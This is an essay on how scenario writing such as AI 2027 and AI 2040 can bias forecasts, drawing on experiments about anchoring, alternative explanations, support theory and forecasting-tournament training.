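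Lifland had already prepared a new version of the model when the critique appeared. In that version, his estimates for the arrival of a superhuman coder were about two years later, with a median of 2030 under his preferred method, and the 10% figure was treated as uncertain. He also agreed to remove one argument for the superexponential curve after the critic showed that the argument was either invalid or evidence for slower progress. The critic thought most of the other objections still applied.

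Readers of the exchange disagreed about how to respond to a bad model. One asked which less shoddy model they should use for decisions about their life. Another replied that a formal model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake America's. A third thought the critique showed only that the research shouldn't persuade anyone who wasn't already convinced. That seems the fairest reading, since a poorly built model can still give an accurate date.

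The critique does show how a story and a model can appear to confirm each other when they aren't independent. The same team produced both, and the model's dates depended heavily on numbers the team chose by judgement. A reader who counts the story as one reason to expect AI soon and the model as another is partly counting the same opinion twice. But publishing the model also let the critic check the code and find the errors, which would not have been possible if the team had only said that 2027 felt about right.

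### Explaining a different outcome

The best-tested remedy for this kind of overconfidence is to explain another outcome as well. Hirt and Markman tested it on 115 baseball fans early in the 1993 season. The fans read about the seven teams in one division, and most then explained how the Montreal Expos might have won it. Some also explained how another team might have won. All the fans then estimated the Expos' chances and predicted the final standings.

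| What the fans explained | Expos' chance of winning | Average predicted place for the Phillies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46% | 2.6 |
| Expos | 69% | 3.2 |
| Expos, then Cardinals | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Cubs | 51% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then another team of their choice | 45% | 2.0 |
| Expos, then Marlins | 64% | 3.3 |

A second explanation removed the effect of the first, unless it was about the Florida Marlins, a new team that nobody expected to win. The Philadelphia Phillies were leading the division at the time and went on to win it, but fans who had explained only an Expos win predicted a lower place for them than fans who had explained nothing. Fans who also explained a win by the Cardinals or Cubs took the Phillies more seriously, so the second explanation seems to have restarted their search for alternatives.

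A scenario writer who wants this benefit needs an alternative they find plausible. Someone who expects AI to automate its own research could explain how a shortage of computing power for experiments might slow that research for a decade. If they choose an alternative they think is silly, they will struggle to explain it and may conclude that their first story was right.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* may have helped its authors in this way when they thought about whether humans would keep control. It is less likely to have made them question the timeline, since both endings follow the same events until the committee's vote. But Hirt and Markman found in another experiment that explaining both a narrow and a convincing win for the same football team also removed the bias, so even a fairly similar story might reduce it.

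As a quicker way to find alternatives, the AI Futures Project suggests asking "what if?" questions about a finished draft. What if alignment is much harder than the writer expects, or the company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator? These questions probably work best if the writer then explains how events would unfold, because just noting a possibility doesn't require setting aside the original story.

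Writers can start even earlier, by sketching two or three different futures before developing any of them. Litchfield and Fan (2007), in *Sequential and simultaneous multiple explanation*, describe an experiment by Anderson in which people explained both possible relationships between two things before they saw any data. This worked as well as explaining the opposite relationship afterwards.

Listing more alternatives doesn't always help. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, researchers asked people to list either 4 or 12 ways a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Those who had to list 12 found it difficult, took the difficulty as a sign that few alternatives existed, and became more inclined to see the actual result as predictable. This didn't happen to people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

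*The Availability Heuristic*, by Kitzmann and Mistele, describes an earlier experiment that fits this. People who recalled six times they had been assertive rated themselves as more assertive than people who recalled 12, because finding 12 was hard. So if a writer runs out of ideas after the fifth alternative future, this may reflect the limits of their imagination.

Litchfield and Fan asked people to explain why a restaurant chain's employees kept stealing. They found that people who produced several explanations were more willing to delay a decision and look for more information. But having several good explanations could also make people feel that they already knew enough. A team with three polished scenarios could feel the same way, even if all three depended on the same unchecked assumption.

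### Outside reviewers

The AI Futures Project's remedy is to have outside reviewers and readers point out what the writers missed. Some research suggests that expecting a review can also help. Hirt and Markman describe an experiment in which people stopped interpreting evidence in a one-sided way when they expected their judgements to be compared with experts' and knew they would have to justify them. Telling people to be unbiased had failed in an earlier study. A writer who knows that a hostile expert will question each step may do more checking than one who has only read about the simulation heuristic.

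More than 100 people gave feedback on *AI 2027* before publication, but they still missed the problems with the timeline model and the graph. Most reviewers were presumably judging whether the story was plausible, and few people will check 300 lines of code unless asked. The critic found so much partly because they examined only one section.

Reviewers who read the whole story may also become more confident in it, for the same reasons writers do. Writers could ask some reviewers to estimate the probability of the main outcome before reading, and give others a single step to examine without the rest of the story. Someone who sees only the claim that an AI can make a year's worth of algorithmic progress in a week will probably ask how, while a reader gripped by the story may want to know what happens next.

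Paying people to find errors, as the AI Futures Project does, is a sensible addition. But $500 is a small reward for a critique almost as long as the document it examined, and the critic would apparently have written it without being paid.

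## Anchoring on one scenario

The AI Futures Project considers relying too much on one's own scenario perhaps the biggest risk, and a writer can do this even after estimating the scenario's probability perfectly. If there is a 30% chance that AI developments as a whole will resemble a group's best guess, a plan that works only in that future has a 70% chance of failing.

For example, the group asks what would happen if AI took longer than expected and China had time to build its own chip supply chain. If superintelligence is two years away, American limits on chip exports could slow China down when it matters most. If it is 15 years away, the same limits might mainly encourage China to make its own chips, leaving America with less influence when it needs it.

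### A plan for the likeliest future

Suppose a government can spend its advanced AI budget in one of two ways. A sprint would spend it all on two years of emergency work to secure AI companies and negotiate with China. A steady programme would spend it over ten years on inspectors, cyber defence and research. The table shows invented probabilities for four futures and a score out of 100 for each policy.

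| Future | Probability | Sprint | Steady programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress, close US–China race | 40% | 90 | 65 |
| Fast progress, one company far ahead | 20% | 30 | 55 |
| Slow progress, a few dominant companies | 25% | 20 | 60 |
| Progress stalls | 15% | 10 | 60 |
| **Expected score** | | **48.5** | **61** |

The expected score is each score multiplied by its probability, then added up. For the sprint, this is

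$$0.40 \times 90 + 0.20 \times 30 + 0.25 \times 20 + 0.15 \times 10 = 48.5$$

The sprint is clearly better in the close race, which is the most likely future at 40%, but much worse in the other three. If those three keep the same relative odds, the sprint becomes the better choice only when the close race is more than 60% likely. A planner who has spent months on a story about a close race may find that future the easiest to imagine, and their estimate of its probability could drift from 40% to 65%. They would then choose the wrong policy despite understanding exactly how both work.

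Concentrating on one future can still be right if the stakes there are much higher. If the steady programme scored only 20 in the close race, perhaps because it would often fail to prevent a catastrophe, its expected score would fall to 43, below the sprint's. People who worry about extinction often have something like this in mind. But the same reasoning applies to less likely futures that are just as dangerous, so a planner who accepts it should prepare for those too.

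### Dates and frames

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a paper for the Brookings Institution, describes anchoring as letting an initial estimate of a risk serve as the basis for all later ones. When the anchor is a date or figure, later estimates stay too close to it. For example, someone who starts from 2027 might move to 2029 after seeing evidence that would have led a person with no date in mind to say 2035.

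People can also anchor on a scenario's picture of who the important actors are, what they want and what counts as winning. A reader might reject every date in *AI 2027* and still come away thinking of AI as a contest between the United States and China in which a few companies build the technology.

A wrong number is usually easier to notice than a wrong frame. Montgomery and Nelson mention that Eliezer Yudkowsky once gave a 90% chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and later called this "complete gibberish". The AI Futures Project also revises its dates regularly. Yet *AI 2040*, written after some of those revisions, still centres on the United States and China. That may be because the frame is correct, but there is no single date on which events would show it to be wrong.

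### Giving forecasters scenarios as advice

Some of the best evidence on numerical anchoring comes from business forecasting. In *Scenarios as channels of forecast advice*, Önkal, Sayım and Gönül (2013) gave participants a series of past figures and a statistical model's forecast of the next one. Each participant also received a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both, or neither. Participants forecast individually, then agreed on forecasts in groups.

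*Judgmental adjustments and scenario use*, a later talk by Önkal, Gönül and Goodwin (2020), summarizes the finding that people with scenarios changed the model's forecast less. Staying close to the model can help or harm, depending on how good the model is. The scenarios also made people more confident in the ranges they gave, though a reminder that the future could go either way would ideally make them less confident.

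Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, then tested pairs of opposing scenarios without a model's forecast. They showed 68 business students 20 weeks of demand for six phones and tablets and asked them to forecast demand in week 21. The researchers had generated the figures randomly around a fixed average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125. The students also decided how many of each product to make, up to a total of 750 units.

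Some students saw only the figures. The others also read a best case and a worst case for each product, written in either mild or strong language. For one phone, the best case described good reviews and an attractive price, while the worst case described a dispute with the supplier of a key part.

| What students received | Average forecasting error (units) | Expected total sales (units) |
|---|---|---|
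| Figures only | 16.9 | 665 |
| Figures and mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Figures and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

The students with scenarios had forecasting errors about 40% larger and made worse production decisions. Commercial forecasting software, using only the figures, had an average error of 10.7 units. Simply making 125 of each product would have given expected sales of 696.

The errors seem to come from how students combined the scenarios with the latest sales figure. People who forecast from a graph tend to give too much weight to the most recent point, even when it is just noise. For the products with steadier demand, a final week 10 units above average raised forecasts by about 11 units among students without scenarios and about 15 among students with them. Goodwin and colleagues infer that students believed whichever scenario matched the latest figure and discounted the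 other. For example, students who saw that a phone's sales had just dipped probably found the supplier dispute convincing.

The scenarios didn't eliminate the students' overconfidence either. The researchers inferred from the students' stated confidence how much the students thought demand varied, and 402 of the 408 estimates were too low. The students still rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

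This was a hard test for scenarios, because a computer had generated the numbers at random and the stories contained no information about them. A good AI scenario may contain real information, and AI progress has no fixed average to return to. The result still casts doubt on the assumption that two opposing stories will cancel out. Someone who has read one fast and one slow AI scenario could believe the fast one after a month of impressive releases and the slow one after a disappointing product, and feel well informed both times.

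An opposing scenario can even make people's forecasts more extreme. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues, 2019), participants forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming that a particular scenario came true. Those who assumed the best case made higher forecasts if they had also seen the worst case, and those who assumed the worst case made lower forecasts if they had also seen the best. Participants who had seen both scenarios were also more confident in their forecasts. The other scenario should have made no difference, because it describes a different future. The same effect could make each of the two endings of *AI 2027* seem more extreme to people who read both.

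Having people write the alternative themselves doesn't always help either. In experiments reported in 2000, Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues asked people to describe a pessimistic scenario for how long a task would take them. This had no effect on their predictions or accuracy, and participants consistently found the pessimistic scenarios less plausible than optimistic ones. Like the baseball fans who had to explain a win by the Florida Marlins, they had an alternative but didn't take it seriously.

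Scenarios did better in an experiment where people had to choose a policy. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery under great uncertainty, using a decision tool based on either scenarios or a forecast. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures. They seem to have paid more attention to the worst cases. In the invented table above, focusing on the worst cases would favour the steady programme, since its lowest score is 55 and the sprint's is 10.

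So a set of scenarios may help people who need a plan that can work even if events surprise them, but mislead those who need a numerical estimate. AI policymakers often need both, because they have to decide what to do and how urgently to do it.

### Security planning

Military and intelligence agencies have used scenarios for much longer than AI researchers have. Montgomery and Nelson argue that anchoring is more likely when planners use only one scenario, but that decision-makers given several often settle on one anyway. This matches what the business students did.

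The way governments commission scenarios can make anchoring worse. According to Montgomery and Nelson, American agencies from DARPA, the military research agency, to the Secret Service ask futurists to explore specific scenarios, which then come to seem more likely. A ministry that asks five teams how to win an AI race with China will get five scenarios that assume a race, and it won't learn whether one is necessary.

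Montgomery and Nelson's most striking example comes from RAND, a think tank that advised the US military. In 1960, 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which they think was highly unlikely. To survive a surprise attack, a country wants missiles on hair-trigger alert and leaders who can decide within minutes. Those arrangements make an accidental launch more likely, so preparing for a surprise attack can increase the risk of an accidental war.

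RAND's defenders could answer that a surprise attack would have been so terrible that it deserved most of the attention, and that visible preparations may have helped to deter one. This is the argument from stakes again, and it has some force, but anyone making it also has to weigh the accidents that the preparations make more likely. A government could similarly make AI accidents more likely if it rushes its own projects because it has planned only for a rival building advanced AI first.

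A single scenario can still be useful if its lessons apply elsewhere. In the 2001 Dark Winter exercise, American policymakers responded to a simulated smallpox attack. Montgomery and Nelson credit it with showing that hospitals lacked spare capacity and that state and federal officials would clash, problems that would matter in many other epidemics.

Montgomery and Nelson advise scenario writers to change the present as little as possible. One of the heroic assumptions they warn against is that humanity will soon reach the "singularity", a point at which AI progress runs away from human control. This advice makes scenarios less fanciful, but it also anchors them to the present. Since 2020, AI capabilities have advanced faster than almost anyone predicted, so a planner who followed the advice closely would have prepared for too little change.

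### Does AI 2040 help to create the race?

*AI 2040* assumes that the United States and China will race unless a carefully verified treaty stops them. The consultant who criticised the scenario for mixing forecast and recommendation doubts this, and thinks safety advocates who repeat the assumption may help make it true.

The word "race" implies that being ahead means winning. The consultant expects that long before superintelligence, AI will cause enough political trouble inside the United States and China to make their leaders cautious. American Republicans remember social media censorship and fear that AI companies will do something similar, while Democrats fear the power of technology entrepreneurs. China's leaders care a lot about stability. AI would help them with surveillance, but it could also give citizens new ways to express discontent.

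The consultant sees no strong reason to think fear of a foreign rival will outweigh these worries. Even at the height of the Cold War, domestic conflicts such as the one over civil rights took up much of America's attention. The United States competed hardest in space, which required little change to the rest of society. The consultant compares the reasoning in *AI 2040* to that of John von Neumann, the mathematician who reportedly favoured a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. His abstract reasoning pointed to a war, but the two superpowers muddled through without one.

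The claim that the race could be self-fulfilling is easier to assess with numbers. Imagine that each country gets 4 points if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If $q$ is the probability that the other country will hold back, the expected scores are

$$\text{hold back: } 4q \qquad\qquad \text{race: } 3q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 2q$$

Holding back is better for each side whenever $q$, the chance that the other will hold back, is above one half. Suppose officials on both sides put $q$ at 60%, then read several influential reports saying that neither can trust the other. If their estimate falls to 40%, both will race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof that the reports were right.

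The result changes if racing alone is worth 5 points instead of 3. Racing then scores $1 + 4q$, which is higher than $4q$ whatever the other side does. More trust wouldn't help, because each country would want to cheat a trusting rival. The countries would need a way to catch cheating, which is why *AI 2040* emphasizes verification so heavily. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how valuable each government thinks a secret lead would be. The consultant's points about domestic politics suggest such a lead would be worth less than it seems from a distance.

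Kokotajlo replied that he was sympathetic to the consultant's criticisms and objected only to the separate charge that *AI 2040* uncritically assumes a sudden leap in AI capabilities. He had also told Lawfare that serious domestic regulation would realistically come before a deal with China. This concedes much of the consultant's argument. The consultant also thinks that a treaty would be sturdier if it grew out of existing domestic rules, and that leaders could use a deal imposed from the top to gain more power at home. *AI 2040* mentions a "Domestic-first Plan A", but the consultant regards it as an aside.

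The scenario's approach has a reasonable defence. If a government prepares verification technology and the other side turns out to be trustworthy, it has mostly wasted money, but it may lose much more if it wrongly relies on trust. This argument supports doing the technical work, but it doesn't justify treating China's hostility as settled. The consultant also doesn't claim that the countries definitely won't race.

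Energy policy offers some precedent for scenarios influencing what they describe. *A collective blueprint, not a crystal ball* (2021) argues that energy scenarios, especially those from established bodies such as the International Energy Agency, affect the energy system whether or not they are accurate, because governments and investors act on them. This influence can also be helpful. Scenarios that gave renewable energy a larger role than the established ones prompted public discussion and research, and the established scenarios eventually gave renewables more weight. *AI 2040* might similarly make a US–China deal easier to imagine while also making the rivalry seem inevitable.

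Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) make a broader version of the consultant's argument in *The Stories We Govern By*. They compare a text from a group that fears extinction, a manifesto by an investor who wants faster progress, and a research philosophy from an institute concerned with present harms. They argue that these narratives treat AI's path as largely fixed and so narrow the policies people consider. Those who fear extinction favour central control, those who want faster progress reject regulation, and some critics of present harms see reform as futile. A comparison of three texts can show how advocates frame AI, but not whether governments follow those advocates.

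### Did AI 2027 change anyone's expectations?

There is little evidence that *AI 2027* changed what officials expect. Vice President Vance's worry that China might not join a pause may well predate his reading of the scenario, since American policymakers had for years treated new technology as a contest with China. Some readers of his interview still thought it was a success that he considered a pause at all.

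At least one official seems to have taken the date seriously. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry and felt misled when a co-author of *AI 2027* publicly gave a later timeline. Marcus is hostile to the scenario, and its authors had said from the start that their estimates were later than the year in the title. But the episode suggests that anchoring on a number can backfire, because a reader who ties the whole argument to one year may discard all of it when the year changes.

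Officials who are new to the subject are probably easier to influence than researchers. At the Harvard talk described earlier, in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 60% of attendees who had known little about AI risk raised their estimates after the event, and none lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Axios reports that *AI 2027* attracted a lot of attention among AI researchers, which doesn't suggest that they agreed with it. Its influence on other scenario writers is easier to trace. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, published five scenarios after *AI 2027*. To estimate how quickly the computing power used to train the largest AI systems would grow, CFG treated the projections in *AI 2027* as a typical upper limit. *AI 2027* projects that this computing power will grow 3.4-fold a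 year for the leading company, and the initial rates in CFG's scenarios range from 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold.

CFG also drew on other research, and 3.4 may be a good estimate. But an official who finds similar growth in computing power in CFG's fastest scenario and *AI 2027* hasn't found two independent forecasts that agree. Kokotajlo and Lifland were also among the experts CFG consulted.

### How to build several scenarios

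The AI Futures Project's main remedy for anchoring is to write many scenarios. The method used by CFG, a think tank, is a good test of this remedy because CFG has explained most of its choices.

CFG cut its original 25 factors to a smaller set, chosen to be as independent of one another as possible. It dropped some because they mattered mainly through their effects on other factors. A public backlash, for instance, matters largely because it could stop companies building bigger models or make a treaty more likely. It dropped others because they were mostly consequences, such as job losses, which depend on how capable AI becomes.

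Nine factors remained:

- AI agents that can do ordinary office tasks
- AI that makes AI research at least three times faster
- safeguards that prevent large-scale misuse
- a method of alignment that works even for AI too advanced for humans to check
- an American lead over China of less than a year
- one developer at least a year ahead of all others
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify
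- an escalating US–China rivalry
- a binding international safety agreement

To reduce the $2^9 = 512$ yes-or-no combinations, the team looked for pairs and triplets of factors that didn't belong together. Ruling out one pair removes a quarter of all combinations, or 128, because the other seven factors can still vary. CFG gives four examples of what it excluded, and these alone would cut the total to 210.

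Most of the exclusions concern consistency or plausibility. For example, CFG thought one developer could hardly be a year ahead of everyone else while America led China by less than a year, unless an international agreement had changed who was developing AI. But CFG also excluded futures in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It says this combination is plausible, but left it out because misuse is more relevant to policymakers and because it wanted a manageable number of scenarios.

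That decision could affect the advice a policymaker takes from the set. Someone deciding whether to ban powerful open-weight models will see them only in futures with large-scale misuse, so a ban will look better than it would across all plausible futures. The Centre for Future Generations does provide some balance, since one ending shows smaller open models being useful and cheap, and the key takeaways mention the benefits of openness. But the set omits the most favourable case for powerful open models, and that omission isn't evidence that the case is unlikely.

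The team then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten typical futures. It chose that number partly to avoid overwhelming readers, and merged variations that it thought wouldn't change the story's policy implications. Twenty outside experts helped it relax some of its assumptions. For example, CFG had assumed that an AI arms race would end in acute conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was also possible, so the published arms-race scenario has one ending for each.

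The method protects against anchoring on a date or a single outcome much better than *AI 2027* does. It protects less well against anchoring on a frame, because the scenarios systematically vary only the factors that CFG chose. Three of its nine factors mention China by name. Public backlash and the 2024 American presidential election were on the original list of 25 but not in the final nine. The consultant's alternative, in which domestic politics makes both governments cautious, is therefore hard to find by working through the 512 combinations. The published scenarios do include a future in which the arms race fades, but mainly because AI turns out less powerful than people expected.

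CFG considered giving its scenarios probabilities but decided against it so that readers would think seriously about each one. This avoids false precision, but someone choosing between policies still has to weigh the scenarios. If they don't do so deliberately, they may treat all five as equally likely or, like the business students, favour whichever fits the latest news. Rough weights may be too high, because considering many scenarios can inflate the probabilities people give them.

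A policymaker could reduce these problems by asking teams with different views of the main actors to write scenarios without seeing each other's work. Goodwin and colleagues suggest something similar for production planning, with one group working from the optimistic scenario and an independent group from the pessimistic one. For AI, at least one team should start from domestic politics and include the race with China only if its story leads to it.

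## Experiments on whether scenario exercises improve forecasts

Commissioning scenarios from independent teams would give a policymaker a wider range of futures to think about, but might not make the policymaker's forecasts more accurate. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested how scenario exercises affected political experts and described the results in chapter 7 of *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

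Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* covers almost 20 years of forecasts by people who typically had a doctorate and about 12 years of experience. For each question, they gave probabilities to three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position at the next election. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' forecasts were barely more accurate than giving every outcome a one-in-three chance, and less accurate than simple rules that project the recent past forwards.

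Tetlock called the better forecasters among the experts "foxes", because they drew on many ideas, distrusted grand theories and changed their minds more readily. He called experts who applied one big idea to everything "hedgehogs". In theory, scenario exercises should help hedgehogs most, since the exercises force people to consider futures that their favourite theory rules out.

### How Canada's futures reached 158%

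In one exercise, Tetlock asked experts whether Canada would break up. Their probabilities initially summed to 100%, as they should. The experts then considered more specific scenarios that combined separatist election wins, referendum results, economic downturns and different levels of acrimony. In one scenario, Quebec secedes, the Maritime provinces stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. After this exercise, the experts' probabilities summed to 158% on average.

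Collins gives 158% as the average total for all the experts and 209% as the total for the foxes. *Mind Wide Open*, by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, also attributes the 158% to the average expert, and says that foxes who specialised in the topic made the worst errors. The exercise therefore did the most harm to the foxes' forecasts, which were usually the best.

LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of the book *Expert Political Judgment*, also titled *Expert Political Judgment*, lists other conditions that strengthened the effect. It was larger for scenarios involving change than for those in which things stayed the same, and it grew as scenarios became more detailed. Knowledge probably strengthened it too, because a specialist on Canada can easily think of reasons why Alberta might leave. Hedgehogs' habit of scoffing at stories that didn't fit their theory partly protected them.

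When they learned that their probabilities didn't add up to 100%, hedgehogs tended to return to the forecasts they had made before the exercise, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities that the exercise had produced.

### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation for totals like these in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of the total support:

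$$P(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

Unpacking an event A into parts reminds people of ways it could happen, which raises the support they see for it, $s(A)$. For example, students put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the three averages added up to 73%. Psychologists call this gap subadditivity.

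An invented version of the Canadian exercise shows how the total can reach 158%. Suppose an expert starts with 70 units of support for Canada staying much as it is, 20 for Quebec staying with far more autonomy, and 10 for a break-up. The expert then imagines several ways Canada could break up, and support for that outcome rises from 10 to 45. Meanwhile "Canada holds together" remains a single phrase with its original 90 units. The judged probability of a break-up is now

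$$\frac{45}{45 + 90} \approx 33\%$$

The expert next does the same for each of the other outcomes, in each case imagining only that outcome in detail.

| Outcome | Probability before | Support after unpacking | Support for the alternatives | Probability after | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays much as it is | 70% | 90 | 30 | 75% | 47% |
| Quebec stays with far more autonomy | 20% | 80 | 80 | 50% | 32% |
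| Canada breaks up | 10% | 45 | 90 | 33% | 21% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | | **158%** | **100%** |

The last column divides each probability by 1.58 so that they add up to 1. The expert now rates a break-up as more than twice as likely as before the exercise, despite having learned nothing new about Canada. The outcomes involving change gained most because there is more to imagine about them than about Canada staying as it is.

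AI scenario writers could make the same mistake. Someone who writes six detailed stories about an AI takeover and one sentence about muddling through should expect their total probability for takeover to be too high, even after adjusting all the probabilities to sum to 100%.

### Did the forecasts get worse?

Collins reports that the accuracy of Tetlock's foxes fell to the level of the hedgehogs after the scenario exercise, even when their forecasts were rescaled. Caplan says the exercise raised people's probabilities for events that didn't happen. LeCompte is more cautious and says there is only limited evidence that the exercise reduced accuracy.

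The caution seems right, because the effect on accuracy depends heavily on what happened to Canada. The original form of the Brier score adds up the squared gaps for every outcome of a question, so it runs from 0 to 2 and, on a yes-or-no question, is double the version defined earlier. In the invented example, if Canada stayed as it is, the expert would score 0.14 with the original forecast and 0.43 with the rescaled one, which is much worse. If Canada had broken up, the exercise would have improved the score from 1.34 to 0.95.

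A test based on two countries therefore can't show whether scenario exercises generally make forecasts worse. They could improve forecasts of events whose probability people underestimate. Unpacking natural deaths, for example, brought the students' estimates closer to the true figure of about 92%. The evidence of incoherence is stronger, because a total probability of 158% is wrong regardless of what happens to Canada.

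A later study of long-range forecasts shows how much scores can depend on one event. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, found that experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had obtained a nuclear weapon before 2022 and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

The experts in the 2005 book also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) that the study had no formal competition with public winners and losers, and that Tetlock had to promise anonymity to persuade wary professionals to take part. If the experts had expected others to see their scores, they might have noticed that their probabilities added up to 158%.

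Scenario exercises did reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to remember one's forecasts as closer to the truth than they were. Thinking about how the past could have turned out differently partly corrected experts' memories of what they had predicted. But when experts broke the alternative histories into more specific ones, the probabilities they assigned added up to well over 100%, especially among foxes.

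### Forty-five minutes of training

Scenarios did better in a much larger experiment. In 2011, IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based teams competed to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, included Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who had earlier arbitrated between Kahneman and Hertwig. Its researchers ran experiments on their own forecasters during the tournament.

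*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to probability training, scenario training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The analysis covered about 1,600 people and 85 questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Forecasters could update their answers until a question closed, and leader boards showed the best scores.

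Probability training taught people to look for similar past cases, average several estimates, extend existing trends and watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught them to generate new futures, take more possibilities seriously and use decision trees.

Both courses improved accuracy, and probability training improved it more. The table gives average Brier scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for questions that were open for at least a month. Forecasters worked alone, worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts, or worked in teams.

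| How forecasters worked | Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| | Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| | Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | None | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| | Scenario | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| | Probability | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| In teams | None | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| | Scenario | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
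| | Probability | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Scenario training seems to have helped mainly in the first week a question was open, when it lowered scores by 0.03 to 0.06 (lower is better). Halfway through the time a question was open, the improvement was at most 0.01, and in the last week teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams. This is possibly because thinking of more futures helps when forecasters have little news to go on, and matters less once events have ruled most of them out.

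*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), a later paper on the same tournament, found no difference between the two courses. It analysed only forecasters who had tried more than 30 questions, which left 384 people for the first year. Their average score was 0.42 without training and 0.38 with either course. The smaller group may explain the disagreement with the earlier paper, since it makes a modest difference between two short courses easy to miss. Both papers found that forecasters did better with scenario training than with no training.

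### What the training taught

The Good Judgment Project's result doesn't necessarily contradict the Canadian one, because the project's forecasters had a very different kind of help. Their scenario training included explicit warnings against telling incoherent stories, predicting too much change, and giving probabilities that sum to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made.

In the training Chang and colleagues describe, forecasters learned to make their probabilities add up, then to challenge their assumptions and identify the main causes at work. They considered the best and worst cases and chose a range they were 95% sure would contain the result. Finally, they learned not to overcorrect for their biases. None of these steps requires writing a detailed scenario like *AI 2027*.

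The experiment tested several techniques together, so the coherence checks alone may have produced the improvement. The tournament also had no group that spent 45 minutes on an unrelated lesson, so some of the benefit could have come from trained forecasters taking the task more seriously. Chang and colleagues found that trained forecasters updated more often in the first year, making 1.58 forecasts per question compared with 1.35 for untrained forecasters, and that this explained part of the gain. But Mellers and colleagues found that both courses still helped after adjusting for how often forecasters updated and how early they started.

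To test whether writing scenarios improves forecasts, researchers would need at least four groups: one that writes scenarios, one that learns the coherence checks, one that does both, and one that spends the same time reading about the question. The Good Judgment Project couldn't make this comparison from its second year onwards, because it had merged the two kinds of training into a single course. That course and its successors improved scores by 6–12% a year, which is impressive for less than an hour's teaching, but the effect of the scenario training can't be separated from the rest.

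Results from the fourth year give limited evidence about which parts of the training mattered. Trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which of ten principles they had used in explaining a forecast. Forecasts that relied on comparison classes, meaning similar past cases, had an average score of 0.17 (lower is better), compared with 0.49 for forecasts that untrained forecasters explained. When the researchers analysed all ten principles together, only the use of comparison classes was significantly linked to better accuracy.

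The principles closest to scenario writing did less well. Forecasters could report considering what the powerful players wanted, how institutions normally behave, or what surprises might occur, but as a group these principles showed no link with accuracy. Forecasters chose their own principles for each question, so they may have used comparison classes on questions that were easier anyway. Comparison classes are also hard to find for superintelligence.

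Training also mattered much less than who was forecasting. The project put the most accurate 2% of its first-year forecasters, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams for the second year. Their average score in the first week of a question was 0.25, compared with 0.40 for ordinary teams with training.

### Accuracy, ranges and decisions

Studies of scenarios often reach different conclusions because they measure different things. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker found that constructing scenarios can widen the ranges people give for uncertain quantities. Since those ranges are usually too narrow, widening them should often be an improvement.

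The widened ranges and the 158% total could well both arise because working through scenarios makes more futures seem possible. Someone asked for a range of dates for AGI may then widen it from 2028–2032 to 2027–2045, which is sensible if they had been overconfident. If they are asked for the probability of each story separately, the same change in their thinking pushes the total above 100%. A scenario writer may therefore get better results by asking for a range of years than by asking how likely each story is.

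*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) measured confidence and uncertainty separately and found that scenarios affected them differently. This is a reason to ask forecasters for both, since a wider range doesn't mean that they feel less sure. Someone can feel surer of their central forecast because it now comes with a story, while also admitting that the result could fall further from it.

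Mellers and colleagues report that probability training improved both forecasters' calibration and their ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Scenario training lowered the Brier score, which reflects both skills, but they don't credit it with improving either one in particular.

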